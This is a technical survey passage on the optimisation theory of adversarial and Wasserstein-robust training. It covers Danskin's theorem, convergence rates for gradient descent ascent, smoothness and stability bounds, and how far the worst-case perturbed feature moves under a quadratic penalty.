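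Training can also end at the kink. If r is larger than |z0|, the robust loss rises in both directions from θ = 0, so the model that minimises it does not use the feature. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proves the corresponding result for linear classifiers with three or more classes. Above some radius, setting all weights to zero minimises the robust loss, and the classifier's output is then constant. The theorem does not cover deep networks, but in the paper's experiments large radii made it harder for deep networks to leave the region where training starts, and some never did.

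### When several features tie for the worst

Danskin's theorem also applies when several features z tie for the maximum loss. The slope of the maximum in a direction d is then the largest value of ⟨∇_θ ℓ(θ; z), d⟩ over the tied features. An appendix to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states that if the loss is convex in θ, the possible slopes (subgradients) are all the weighted averages of the gradients at the tied features.

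Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger corollary that, in fixed-radius training, a small step against the gradient at any worst-case input lowers the robust loss, provided that gradient is not zero. This can fail when several inputs are tied for worst case. For example, in the bilinear loss with z0 = 1, r = 1.2 and θ = 0, every feature from −0.2 to 2.2 gives the same loss. The gradient at z = 2.2 is 2.2, so the update makes θ negative. The worst-case feature is then −0.2, and the robust loss rises by 0.2 per unit that θ moves. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the same failure in general terms. It also describes a 2023 remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction, which computes the gradients at several adversarial examples and searches for the combination that gives the steepest descent.

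A poor inner search causes a different failure. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case where the gradient at a suboptimal feature is zero, so training stops. The same can happen with the bilinear loss at θ = 1, where the correct gradient is 2.2 but a search that stopped at z = 0 would return a gradient of 0. With a penalty above L_zz, no two features tie for the worst case, and the error from a poor search is bounded.

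### Convergence of the training loop

The training loop of Sinha and colleagues needs only an approximate worst case at each step: a feature whose inner objective is within a tolerance η of the maximum. Let Δ be the gap between the starting value of F and its lowest possible value, and σ a bound on the length of the parameter gradient. With a constant step size α = √(2Δ/(L_φσ²T)), their Theorem 2 gives, after T steps,

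average of E‖∇F(θ_t)‖² ≤ σ√(8L_φΔ/T) + 2L_θz²η/(γ − L_zz).

In the proof, smoothness ensures that each step lowers F, on average, by at least (α/2)‖∇F‖² minus L_φα²σ²/2 from the length of the step and α/2 times the squared gradient error from the inexact feature. Summing over T steps and dividing by αT/2 bounds the average squared gradient by 2Δ/(αT) + L_φασ² plus the squared gradient error. The chosen α makes the first two terms equal, and their sum is the square-root term. Strong concavity places any feature whose objective value is within η of the maximum at most √(2η/(γ − L_zz)) from z*, and L_θz converts that distance into a bound on the gradient error. The published theorem assumes only that σ² bounds the variance of the sampled gradient. Under that assumption, the steps of its proof give √18 instead of √8 for large T, which leaves the rate unchanged.

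The square-root term falls in proportion to 1/√T, the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on a smooth non-convex loss. Because the bound applies to the squared length of the gradient, halving the length takes 16 times as many steps. The theorem guarantees only a small gradient, which could occur near a poor local minimum or a saddle point.

The second term does not shrink with T, so longer training cannot make up for an inaccurate inner search. In the running example it is about 1.4η. The inner search converges linearly, and with these constants one or two extra ascent steps reduce η to a quarter of its value, which halves the gradient error. As γ approaches L_zz, the term grows and the inner search slows down.

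Methods that skip most of the inner search give up this control. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, examine a method that perturbs the representation fed to a network's final linear layer, taking one ascent step inside a fixed ball. They consider this a poor approximation of both the robust loss and its gradient, and replace the search with a formula. The formula is exact for two classes with the logistic loss, and in the one-feature example the worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(−θz0 + r|θ|)). For more classes, it gives only an upper bound on the robust loss.

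### Alternating single steps

The worst-case feature moves slowly between parameter updates, so the inner search need not start afresh each time. In *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019) studied an algorithm that alternates one ascent step on the feature with one much smaller descent step on the parameters. The feature may lag behind its current optimum, but the small parameter steps limit how far the optimum moves and therefore limit the lag.

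Their theory covers any objective that is jointly ℓ-smooth in its two arguments and μ-strongly concave in the second. With κ = ℓ/μ, the maximiser is κ-Lipschitz in the parameters and the maximised function is smooth with constant ℓ + κℓ. Lemma 1 gives the same result if ℓ replaces all four constants and μ replaces γ − L_zz. However, using one constant makes the bound less precise. For the bilinear loss with γ = 4, the joint constant must also cover the curvature of the penalty, so it is about 4.24. The resulting smoothness bound is about 8.7, while the true value is 1/4.

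The number of gradient evaluations needed to bring the gradient's length below ε grows as κ²/ε² with exact gradients and κ³/ε⁴ with sampled ones. If the inner problem is concave but not strongly concave, the bounds become 1/ε⁶ and 1/ε⁸, and they use a weaker notion of a small gradient that allows the objective to have kinks. With exact gradients, halving ε multiplies the bound by 4 under strong concavity and by 64 without it.

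Lin and colleagues also tried the method on the penalised problem from Sinha's group, using networks with ELU activations on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. At penalties of 0.8 and 2.6 in the scaling used here, it reached higher test accuracy than a version with 20 ascent steps per update in the same amount of time. The gain was largest on CIFAR-10.

Their later paper, *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (2024), gives explicit step sizes for the smooth, strongly concave case: 1/ℓ for the feature and 1/(16(κ + 1)²ℓ) for the parameters. In this setting, any gradient-based method needs at least on the order of √κ/ε² gradient evaluations in the worst case, and more complicated nested algorithms already match that bound up to logarithmic factors. The paper also extends the theory to objectives with kinks, where the method needs about 1/ε⁶ gradient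 evaluations even under strong concavity. This extension is of limited help with ReLU networks because it still requires concavity in the feature, and an upward kink in the feature breaks concavity however large the penalty is.

### How badly a fixed radius breaks smoothness

For fixed-radius training, Liu and colleagues proved that the gradient of the robust loss changes between θ1 and θ2 by at most

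L_θθ‖θ1 − θ2‖ + 2rL_θz.

The second term remains even when the two settings are very close, because two worst-case inputs inside the same ball can lie up to 2r apart. The bilinear loss reaches this limit at θ = 0, where the gradient jumps by exactly 2r. Later authors call the property approximate smoothness. Liu and colleagues used it to bound how often large gradients occur late in training. For k ≥ 2, the probability that the gradient's norm exceeds k·r·L_θz is below 4/(k² − 2k + 4), which is one third at k = 4. This result is consistent with gradients that never vanish, but it does not prove that they occur.

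Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, objected that this analysis ignores how the worst-case input depends on the parameters. If that input is Lipschitz in θ with constant C, the robust loss is smooth with constant L_θθ + C·L_θz. Lemma 1 has the same form, with C = L_zθ/(γ − L_zz). For a linear classifier with two classes and a Euclidean ball, they found C = r/‖θ‖_min, where ‖θ‖_min is the smallest length the weight vector takes, so the loss is smooth away from θ = 0. If the attack limits each coordinate separately instead, the worst-case input is at a corner of a box and jumps whenever a weight changes sign, which puts a kink in the loss. In a model with many weights, some weight changes sign far more often than the whole weight vector passes through zero. Fixed-radius training therefore looks better for Euclidean attacks than for the per-pixel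 attacks common in image research.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, show that these kinks affect even logistic regression. If an attack can change each feature by up to r, the robust loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩ + r‖w‖₁)), where y is the label (1 or −1) and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. They study gradient descent with any constant step size on data that a linear classifier can separate even after the attack. On any single dataset, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest robust margin, and the robust loss goes to zero at a rate of about 1/t after t steps. But no rate holds for all datasets, because for any r and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss is still above its lowest possible value by a constant that depends only on r. The loss can also increase infinitely often,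 whereas in ordinary logistic regression it eventually falls at every step.

### Overfitting and approximate smoothness

The leftover term 2rL_θz may also help explain why adversarial training generalises poorly. In robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall partway through training while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, studied it by asking how far the trained parameters move when one of n training examples changes. If the loss is convex in the parameters, with parameter gradients no longer than G, the expected gap between test and training loss is at most

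G(2rL_θz + 2G/n) × (the sum of the step sizes).

More data shrinks only the 2G/n part. With G and L_θz equal to 1, r = 0.03, 50,000 examples and step sizes summing to 10, that part contributes 0.0004 and the remaining term contributes 0.6. An attack that fails to find the worst-case perturbation adds its error to r, so the bound also predicts that training with weak attacks generalises worse.

A large upper bound alone does not show that the gap occurs. As further evidence, Xiao and colleagues prove that the instability grows at least as fast as r√T and report experiments on four image datasets. If the inner problem is strongly concave, the surrogate is smooth and the leftover term disappears. They doubt that this explains practical results, because the inner problem is not strongly concave for the networks people train.

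*PRBench* (2025) derives approximate smoothness for the cross-entropy loss from Lipschitz conditions on the classifier itself. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) uses a Moreau envelope to remove the leftover term. The envelope replaces the robust loss at θ with the minimum, over parameters w, of the robust loss at w plus ‖w − θ‖²/(2τ), for some τ > 0. Applied to r|θ|, it replaces the kink at zero with the parabola θ²/(2τ) for θ within τr of zero. The resulting algorithm has a stability bound without the extra term, and it reduced robust overfitting in the paper's experiments.

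### Smoothing the maximum itself

Recent work on Wasserstein robustness instead uses entropic smoothing, which replaces the inner maximum over all features with a soft maximum, τ times the logarithm of the average of exp(value/τ) over randomly drawn features. If the only candidate features are z0 − r and z0 + r, the soft maximum of the bilinear loss is θz0 + τ log cosh(rθ/τ). For small τ, this is close to θz0 + r|θ| but has no kink. Its curvature at θ = 0 is r²/τ, so reducing τ makes the approximation more accurate but requires smaller steps.

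Le (2025), in *Entropic smoothing and gradient approximation for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization*, proved that the gradients of the smoothed objective converge to subgradients of the original objective as τ goes to zero. Under additional regularity, Le also gave convergence rates, up to sampling error, for training that lowers τ as it proceeds.

*First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of smoothing to optimise the penalty along with the parameters. If the radius ρ exceeds a constant m_c that depends on the moving cost, the best penalty lies between 0 and 2M/(ρ − m_c), where M is the largest magnitude of the loss. The smoothed objective has a Lipschitz gradient over that range, including penalties below L_zz, where Lemma 1 does not apply. Sampling then becomes the difficulty, since in high dimensions few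 random features are likely to land near the worst one.

Gao and Liu (2026), in *An Efficient Stochastic First-Order Algorithm for Nonconvex–Strongly Concave Minimax Optimization*, weaken the requirement of Lipschitz gradients but still require the inner problem to be strongly concave in the feature. Their algorithm keeps a running average of the parameter gradients (momentum) and rescales it to length one before each step, so the step size alone sets how far the parameters move, even when a gradient is suddenly steep. With high probability, the algorithm reaches a gradient of length ε in about 1/ε⁴ sampled gradients, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the same dependence on ε as in the smooth case.

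## How far the worst-case feature can move

The worst-case feature drifts by a limited amount between training steps. Its displacement, which is its distance from the original feature z0, is a separate quantity. A bound on the displacement shows which region the perturbed feature stays in, and therefore where a local Lipschitz constant is valid. It also shows how much robustness a penalty provides, because training on features that barely move makes a model robust only to small changes.

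A loss with Lipschitz constant L0 rises by at most L0 per unit of distance, while the penalty rises with the square of the distance, so the penalty outweighs the gain once the distance exceeds some multiple of L0/γ. Different arguments give multiples of 5, 2 and 1, and the bound is often much smaller if the loss is smooth. The feature z can be a raw input or an internal representation, and it can be any vector except in the passages about restricted feature sets.

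### Second-order growth

A function f with minimiser a satisfies second-order growth with constant m > 0 if

f(z) ≥ f(a) + m‖z − a‖² for all z.

In other words, the graph of f lies on or above a bowl whose lowest point touches the graph at a. Elsewhere f may have kinks, jumps or other local minima. Since the bowl rises in every direction from a, a is the only global minimiser.

Strong convexity with constant μ implies second-order growth with m = μ/2. To see this, take any point z and look at the point a fraction t of the way from a to z. By strong convexity, the value of f there is at most

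(1 − t) f(a) + t f(z) − (μ/2) t(1 − t)‖z − a‖².

That value is also at least f(a), the minimum. Subtracting f(a) and dividing by t gives f(z) − f(a) ≥ (μ/2)(1 − t)‖z − a‖², and letting t go to zero gives the growth condition. The argument doesn't use derivatives and holds on any convex set. *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (2018) uses the same implication to study how the best compromise between several objectives moves when their weights change.

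The converse is false. The function z² + 10 sin²(z) is never below z², so it satisfies second-order growth at zero with m = 1. But its second derivative, 2 + 20 cos(2z), falls as low as −18, and the function has two more local minima near z = ±2.84. A gradient search could stop at either of them, so second-order growth limits where good solutions can be without making them easy to find.

Under the growth condition, if f(z) is within η of the minimum, then z is within √(η/m) of the minimiser. *Near-Optimal Convex Simple Bilevel Optimization with a Bisection Method* (2024) proves a version for other powers: if f rises by at least (α/r) times the distance to the power r, the distance is at most (rη/α)^(1/r). With α = r and η = 0.0001, this bound is 0.0001 for r = 1, 0.01 for r = 2 and 0.1 for r = 4. The bound is looser for larger r because f can be flatter near the minimiser.

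### Bonnans and Shapiro's stability result

The standard tool for comparing the minimisers of two functions is Proposition 4.32 of Bonnans and Shapiro (2000), in *Perturbation Analysis of Optimization Problems*, which Volpi and colleagues restate and use. Suppose f0 satisfies second-order growth with constant m at its minimiser a, and the difference f0 − f1 is κ-Lipschitz. Then any z whose value f1(z) is within η of the lowest value of f1 satisfies

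‖z − a‖ ≤ κ/m + √(η/m).

For the proof, let d = ‖z − a‖. By growth, m d² ≤ f0(z) − f0(a). The right-hand side equals the change in f0 − f1 from a to z, plus f1(z) − f1(a). The change is at most κd, and f1(z) − f1(a) is at most η because f1(a) cannot be below the minimum of f1. So

m d² ≤ κd + η.

Solving this quadratic inequality gives d ≤ (κ + √(κ² + 4mη))/(2m). The square root is at most κ + 2√(mη), which yields the result. The same proof works inside a neighbourhood of a if the growth and Lipschitz conditions hold there and z lies in it.

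Only f0 has to satisfy the growth condition. The other function may have several minimisers or none, and it need not be differentiable. This suits robust training, where the penalty has a simple shape and the loss does not.

The constant κ limits the slope of the difference between the functions, which is a stronger requirement than limiting its height. For example, lowering f0(z) = z² by 0.0001 in a very narrow dip at z = 0.01 makes the values at 0 and 0.01 tie, so a change of height 0.0001 creates a minimiser 0.01 away. Tilting f0 by a slope of 0.0001 moves the minimiser by only 0.00005. Gfrerer and Klatte (2016), in *Lipschitz and Hölder stability of optimization problems and generalized equations*, use the term upper Lipschitz stability for movement at most proportional to a perturbation, and upper Hölder stability for movement at most proportional to its square root. Bonnans and Shapiro's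 bound has one term of each type, the first linear in κ and the second proportional to the square root of η.

Under these assumptions, the bound κ/m cannot be replaced by a smaller multiple of κ/m. Let f0(z) be the larger of mz² and κ|z|, which has its minimum at 0, and let f1(z) = f0(z) − κz. Then f1 is zero on the interval from 0 to κ/m and positive elsewhere, so κ/m is one of its minimisers. The bound halves to κ/(2m) if both functions satisfy growth with constant m. If their minimisers are a distance d apart, each function rises by at least m d² between its own minimiser and the other's. The two rises sum to at most κd, so 2m d² ≤ κd.

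Allowing approximate minimisers matters because f1 may have no exact one. *Non-existence of perturbed solutions under a second-order sufficient condition* (Wachsmuth, 2022) shows that, in finite dimensions, growth near a minimiser ensures that a small enough linear tilt of slope κ leaves a local minimiser within κ/m of the original. The proof uses the fact that a continuous function always has a minimum on a small closed ball, and growth keeps that minimum away from the boundary.

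In infinite dimensions this can fail. Wachsmuth considers pairs consisting of a number t and a function u on the interval from 0 to 1 with values between −t and t. The quantity to minimise is

t² + ∫U² − ½∫u² − ht,

where U is the running integral of u. For h = 0 the minimiser is t = 0 and u = 0, and growth holds with m = 1/12. For every h > 0 there is no minimiser, not even a local one. If u flips faster and faster between −t and t, its running integral approaches zero and the objective approaches t²/2 − ht, but no function reaches that limit. The best approximate solutions lie about 1.4h from the origin, well within the bound of 12h. A network's features are finite lists of numbers, so the difficulty does not arise for them. A Lipschitz loss minus a quadratic penalty is continuous and falls to −∞ far from z0, so it has a maximiser on any non-empty closed set.

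### The bound of Volpi and colleagues

In Lemma 3, Volpi and colleagues apply the stability result by comparing the true objective with one that replaces the loss with its tangent at z0,

ℓ1(z) = ℓ(z0) + ⟨∇ℓ(z0), z − z0⟩.

With the signs reversed, so that maximising becomes minimising, the two objectives are

f0(z) = −ℓ1(z) + (γ/2)‖z − z0‖²

f1(z) = −ℓ(z) + (γ/2)‖z − z0‖².

The function f0 is strongly convex with constant γ, so m = γ/2, and its minimiser is z0 + ∇ℓ(z0)/γ. The penalties cancel in the difference f0 − f1, leaving ℓ − ℓ1. Both the loss and its tangent are L0-Lipschitz, so κ = 2L0. For any feature z_η whose objective is within the tolerance η of the maximum, the stability result gives

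‖z_η − z0 − ∇ℓ(z0)/γ‖ ≤ 4L0/γ + √(2η/γ).

The tangent's maximiser is itself at most L0/γ from z0, so the displacement is at most

5L0/γ + √(2η/γ).

The lemma holds for every positive penalty, including those below L_zz. Its assumptions include a Lipschitz gradient, but the proof uses only the loss's Lipschitz constant and the existence of a gradient at z0.

Leaving the tangent out of f0 gives a tighter bound on displacement. f0 is then just the penalty, with minimiser z0 and m = γ/2. The difference f0 − f1 is the loss, so κ = L0 and the displacement is at most 2L0/γ + √(2η/γ). For an exact maximiser, this bound also implies the lemma, because a feature within 2L0/γ of z0 is within 3L0/γ of the tangent's maximiser, which is inside the lemma's bound of 4L0/γ.

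The factor matters because Volpi and colleagues cube the displacement bound when they estimate how close the worst-case feature comes to a Newton step. Reducing the factor from 5 to 2 makes the cubed term about 16 times smaller, and reducing it to 1 makes the term 125 times smaller.

### Reducing the factor to one

The bound of 2L0/γ also follows from comparing the worst-case feature z* with z0 directly. Staying at z0 incurs no penalty, so moving to z* must raise the loss by at least the penalty. If d is the displacement, this means

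(γ/2)d² ≤ ℓ(z*) − ℓ(z0) ≤ L0 d,

and so d ≤ 2L0/γ. The comparison requires nothing of the feature set except that it contains z0.

Comparing z* with a point between it and z0 halves the bound. Let z be any feature within η of the maximum, d its displacement, and r = L0/γ. If d is greater than r, let p be the point on the segment from z0 to z at distance r from z0. Moving back from z to p lowers the penalty by (γ/2)(d² − r²). It lowers the loss by at most L0(d − r), which equals γr(d − r). The objective therefore rises by at least

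(γ/2)(d² − r²) − γr(d − r) = (γ/2)(d − r)².

It cannot rise by more than η, so

d ≤ L0/γ + √(2η/γ).

This argument uses no derivatives, so it covers ReLU networks. It requires p to be an allowed feature, which is always true if the feature set is convex. If the loss is differentiable and z can be any vector, the bound has a shorter proof for an exact maximiser. As in the analysis of gradient ascent, z* = z0 + ∇ℓ(z*)/γ, so the displacement is exactly ‖∇ℓ(z*)‖/γ, which is at most L0/γ because the gradient's length is at most L0.

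The linear loss L0·z reaches this bound for every tolerance. Its worst-case feature is L0/γ above z0, and moving a further √(2η/γ) lowers the objective by exactly η. Any smaller bound would need more information about the loss than L0. The bound does not depend explicitly on the number of coordinates, although a network's L0 may grow with its input size.

Without convexity, the factor of 2 can be unavoidable. Suppose that the only allowed features are 0 and 1, with z0 = 0, γ = 4 and loss 2z, so that L0 = 2. Moving to 1 raises the loss by 2 but adds a penalty of 4 × ½ = 2, so both features are worst cases. The worst case at 1 is a distance of 1 from z0, which equals 2L0/γ. If every value between 0 and 1 were also allowed, the worst case would be 0.5, which equals L0/γ. Word counts and yes-or-no answers can have similar gaps between allowed values, so 2L0/γ is the safe choice for them.

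### Bounds from the gradient at the original feature

Both L0/γ and 2L0/γ use the steepest slope anywhere, even if the loss is nearly flat around z0. With a Lipschitz gradient, the slope at z0 limits the slope at z*. The gradient changes by at most L_zz·d over the displacement d, so its length at z* lies between ‖∇ℓ(z0)‖ − L_zz d and ‖∇ℓ(z0)‖ + L_zz d. That length also equals γd, as shown above. Rearranging gives, for γ > L_zz,

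‖∇ℓ(z0)‖/(γ + L_zz) ≤ ‖z* − z0‖ ≤ ‖∇ℓ(z0)‖/(γ − L_zz).

Neither bound can be tightened, because quadratic losses attain both. The displacement equals the upper bound when the loss curves upward at the constant rate L_zz, and the lower bound when it curves downward at that rate.

Where the gradient at a feature is not zero, the lower bound is positive, so the worst-case feature moves under any finite penalty. Where the gradient is zero, both bounds are zero and the feature does not move. That is no longer guaranteed if the penalty is below L_zz. For example, the loss (5/2)z² minus a small multiple of z⁴ has zero gradient at z = 0, but with γ = 4 the worst-case features lie on either side of zero.

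Restricting z to a convex set preserves the upper bound but not the lower one. If z0 is a pixel at maximum brightness and the loss increases with brightness, the worst-case feature is z0 itself, however steep the loss is.

### The bounds in the running example

In the running example, L0 = 2, L_zz = 1, the gradient at z0 = 1 has size 0.238, and the worst-case feature at γ = 4 is 0.933.

| Quantity | What it requires | Value |
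|---|---|---|
| 5L0/γ | Lipschitz loss with a gradient at z0; any vector allowed | 2.5 |
| 2L0/γ | Lipschitz loss | 1.0 |
| L0/γ | Lipschitz loss; convex feature set | 0.5 |
| Gradient size at z0, divided by γ − L_zz | Smooth loss; γ > L_zz; convex feature set | 0.079 |
| True displacement | | 0.067 |
| Gradient size at z0, divided by γ + L_zz | Smooth loss; any vector allowed | 0.048 |

The bound from Volpi and colleagues is about 37 times the true displacement, while the gradient-based upper bound is only 19% too large. The true displacement is the size of the slope at z* divided by γ, or 0.268/4. L0/γ is larger only because it uses L0 = 2 instead of that slope.

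A local constant can replace the global one. The bound L0/γ = 0.5 places z* between 0.5 and 1.5, where the slope never exceeds 0.54 in absolute value. Dividing the maximum slope on this interval by γ gives a new bound of 0.134. This confines z* to a smaller interval with a smaller maximum slope, and repeating the step twice gives bounds of 0.075 and 0.068. Each bound is valid because the previous one has already shown that z* lies in the interval. Finding the steepest slope on an interval is easy in one dimension, but for a deep network, finding even an upper limit on the slope in a region can take a lot of computation.

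The Lipschitz bound, L0/γ, is less pessimistic when the penalty is lower. At γ = 1.1, the true displacement is 0.46 and L0/γ is 1.8, while the gradient-based bound has grown to 2.4 because γ is close to L_zz. At γ = 0.5, the gradient-based bound does not apply. The worst-case feature is −2.99, where the model is confidently wrong, and its displacement of 3.99 is just below the Lipschitz bound of 4.

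The tolerance η also needs to be small compared with the increase in the objective from z0 to z*. At γ = 4, that increase is only about 0.008, so a search with a tolerance of 0.01 could return z0 itself. The lower bound of 0.048 would then not hold, because it applies to exact maximisers. With η = 0.001, every acceptable answer lies within √(2η/(γ − L_zz)), or 0.026, of the worst-case feature.

### Two hard cases

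A bounded displacement does not imply a unique or stable worst case. Take the loss L0|z| and put z0 at the kink, z0 = 0. The objective can be rewritten as

L0|z| − (γ/2)z² = L0²/(2γ) − (γ/2)(|z| − L0/γ)².

When z0 = 0, the penalised objective has two maximisers, L0/γ and −L0/γ, and both are as far from z0 as a convex feature set allows. With L0 = 2 and γ = 4, they are 0.5 and −0.5. If z0 is 0.001, the only worst case is 0.501, and if z0 is −0.001, it is −0.501. Changing z0 by 0.002 therefore moves the worst case by 1.002. Raising the penalty γ brings the two maximisers closer together but never merges them.

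Bonnans and Shapiro's result still applies when f0 is the penalty, which has a single minimiser at z0, so the displacement stays bounded. Using the result to show that z* itself is stable would require the negated objective to grow around a single minimiser, but here it has two.

A weaker form of growth still holds. In *Robust Solutions of Nonlinear Least Squares Problems via Min-max Optimization*, Chen and Kelley (2024) measure growth by the distance to the nearest solution in a set. The formula above shows that the negated objective grows at exactly the rate m = γ/2 away from the pair of maximisers. A small tilt of the loss therefore leaves the worst case close to one of the two original positions, but does not determine which one.

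Smooth losses can behave in the same way when the penalty is below L_zz. In the running example with γ = 0.5 and z0 = 2, the worst-case features are 1.915 and −1.915, which are 0.085 and 3.915 away from z0. The worst case is only the distant feature if z0 is slightly smaller, and only the near one if z0 is slightly larger.

The loss (b/2)z², with b > 0, has the opposite problem. It has L_zz = b but no finite L0. For γ > b there is exactly one worst-case feature, and its displacement is

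b|z0|/(γ − b).

With b = 1 and z0 = 1, the displacement is 1/3 at γ = 4, 1 at γ = 2, 10 at γ = 1.1 and 100 at γ = 1.01. At γ = 1 there is no maximiser. No bound of the form (constant)/γ holds for this loss, because the displacement grows without limit as γ decreases to 1, while (constant)/γ stays finite.

A finite L0 thus keeps the displacement bounded at every positive penalty, with or without smoothness. Uniqueness requires more. Second-order growth of the negated objective is enough, and a smooth loss with γ > L_zz guarantees it. Growth also provides stability, because shifting z0 by a vector v changes the objective only by a constant and a linear term of slope γ‖v‖. Strong concavity with constant γ − L_zz then limits the movement of the worst case to

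γ‖v‖/(γ − L_zz).

In the running example, the bound allows the worst-case feature to move up to 4/3 units per unit shift in z0, and it actually moves about 1.13. The quadratic loss reaches the bound, so at γ = 1.01 its worst-case feature moves 101 times as far as the data.

The worst-case feature can be unique even when the loss is not smooth. For example, the loss −L0|z| has a kink but is concave, so subtracting the penalty leaves a strongly concave objective for every γ > 0.

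### Growth conditions in robust optimisation

Researchers in robust optimisation use the same reasoning to study how far a solution moves when it is protected against bad data. Chen and Kelley compare ordinary least squares with a version in which an adversary alters the data. F(x) is the vector of errors at parameters x, and the adversary adds to it a combination of r fixed patterns, with coefficients between −δ and δ. If C is the matrix of patterns, the robust objective equals the ordinary one plus a constant and 2δ‖CᵀF(x)‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values.

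If the robust objective has growth constant α and CᵀF is L-Lipschitz, any ordinary solution in the region where these conditions hold is within

2δ√r·L/α

of a robust solution. This is κ/m again, since the extra term has Lipschitz constant at most 2δ√r·L. The bound shrinks in proportion to δ, so slight uncertainty in the data calls for only a slight change in the fit.

For example, suppose we fit one number to the data 0, 0 and 3, and an adversary can shift each value by up to δ. Ordinary least squares gives the mean, 1. For δ below 3, the robust answer is 1 − δ/3, which is closer to the median, 0. Here r = 3, L = √3 and α = 3, so the bound is 2δ, six times the true movement. Most of the excess comes from ignoring cancellation. As the estimate increases from 0 to 3, two absolute errors rise and one falls, so the extra term has slope 2δ instead of the assumed 6δ. Using that slope and the growth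 of both objectives gives the exact movement, δ/3.

Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026), in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, apply growth to decisions based on predictions. A model predicts a vector of costs c, such as the cost of using each link in a network, and an optimiser chooses a decision w from a set of permitted ones. To protect against errors of length up to λ in the predicted costs, the optimiser minimises

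c·w + λ‖w‖,

where λ‖w‖ is the most that such an error can add. Without this term, a tiny change in c can make the best decision jump from one corner of the permitted set to another. The training loss then jumps too, which makes the prediction model harder to train.

They prove that if the robust objective is strongly convex with constant μ, the decision moves by at most 2/μ per unit change in predicted cost. Their proof uses growth, with constant μ/2, at only one of the two decisions being compared. Using it at both, as in the halved bound above, tightens the bound to 1/μ. They deduce from their bound on the decision's movement that their training loss is Lipschitz in the prediction, with constant 4λ/μ.

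The Euclidean norm is linear along any ray from the origin, so it does not satisfy the strong convexity assumption, contrary to what Caunhye and colleagues state. If w is a single number between 1 and 2, the robust objective is (c + λ)w, and the best decision jumps from 1 to 2 as c falls past −λ. Without protection, the same jump occurs at c = 0. Using (λ/2)‖w‖² instead would remove the jump, because that term is strongly convex with constant λ.

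The original norm satisfies the assumption for some common decision sets. If w must divide one unit of resources between two uses, the permitted decisions form a segment of a line that does not pass through the origin. Along this segment, the norm curves enough to make the objective strongly convex with constant λ/2. More generally, the assumption holds on a bounded set if all the permitted decisions lie in a flat space that does not contain the origin, such as when the decision must send a fixed amount of flow through a network.

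In network-flow experiments with contaminated data, Caunhye and colleagues found that the robust method had lower and steadier losses than the standard one. On a network with 20 nodes and 60 links, the average loss from poor decisions was 7.8 with the robust method and 28.6 with the standard one. These results support protecting the decision itself, but the experiments did not measure μ or test how close the bound of 2/μ is to the actual movement.

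## Where the worst-case feature lands, and training in feature space

The displacement bounds confine the worst-case feature to a ball around z0 but do not give its position within it. If the loss also has a Lipschitz Hessian, the gradient and Hessian at z0 are enough to predict that position closely. Volpi and colleagues proved such a result for the last hidden layer of a network. They used it to motivate a training method for single-source domain generalisation, in which a model learns from one dataset and must work on others whose style differs, such as photographs taken in different weather.

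### Paying for movement in the last hidden layer

Write z(x) for the last hidden layer's output on input x. Their surrogate is then

φ_γ(x0) = max over x of [ ℓ(x) − (γ/2)‖z(x) − z(x0)‖² ].

Recolouring a photograph can change every pixel while leaving its features almost unchanged, so a feature-based penalty for this change is small, while a pixel-based penalty is large. The approach assumes that the distance between learned features reflects difference in meaning.

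Only a linear map and a softmax (which turns scores into probabilities) follow the last hidden layer, so the loss is a smooth function of z even if earlier layers contain ReLUs. The loss need not be smooth in x, and the objective need not be concave in x, so gradient ascent on the image can still stop at a poor local maximum. Volpi and colleagues point out that linear networks avoid this problem because the cost is then strongly convex in x. Strong convexity requires that the linear map lose no information. With fewer features than pixels, some changes to the image have zero cost, but in a linear network they don't affect the loss either.

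### The regularised Newton step

Let H be the Hessian of the loss at z0, and replace the loss with its quadratic approximation there. If γ > L_zz, the approximate objective has a single maximiser,

ẑ = z0 + (γI − H)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z0),

where I is the identity matrix. Newton's method also jumps to the stationary point of a quadratic approximation, but without the penalty that point could be very far away or could be a minimum. Adding γI, known as Tikhonov regularisation, prevents both. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, the step is the gradient's component divided by γ − h, so the feature moves further where the loss curves upward.

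In the running example, H is 0.420, so the step has length 0.238/(4 − 0.420) = 0.0666, compared with a true displacement of 0.0670. A plain gradient step, which divides by γ alone, has length 0.0596.

For an exact maximiser z*, Theorem 1 of Volpi and colleagues is

‖z* − ẑ‖² ≤ (L_2 / (3(γ − L_zz))) × [ (5L0/γ)³ + (L0/(γ − L_zz))³ ].

The proof compares the true inner objective g with its quadratic version g2. No eigenvalue of H exceeds L_zz, so g2 is strongly concave with constant γ − L_zz. Since ẑ maximises g2,

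((γ − L_zz)/2)‖z* − ẑ‖² ≤ g2(ẑ) − g2(z*).

(The published proof has the right-hand side with its sign reversed, which does not affect the conclusion.) Both objectives contain the same penalty, so at distance r from z0 they differ by at most L_2·r³/6. Replacing g2 with g at both points therefore adds at most

(L_2/6) × (‖ẑ − z0‖³ + ‖z* − z0‖³).

The remaining term, g(ẑ) − g(z*), is at most zero because z* maximises g. The theorem follows from bounding the displacement of z* by 5L0/γ and the length of the Newton step by L0/(γ − L_zz).

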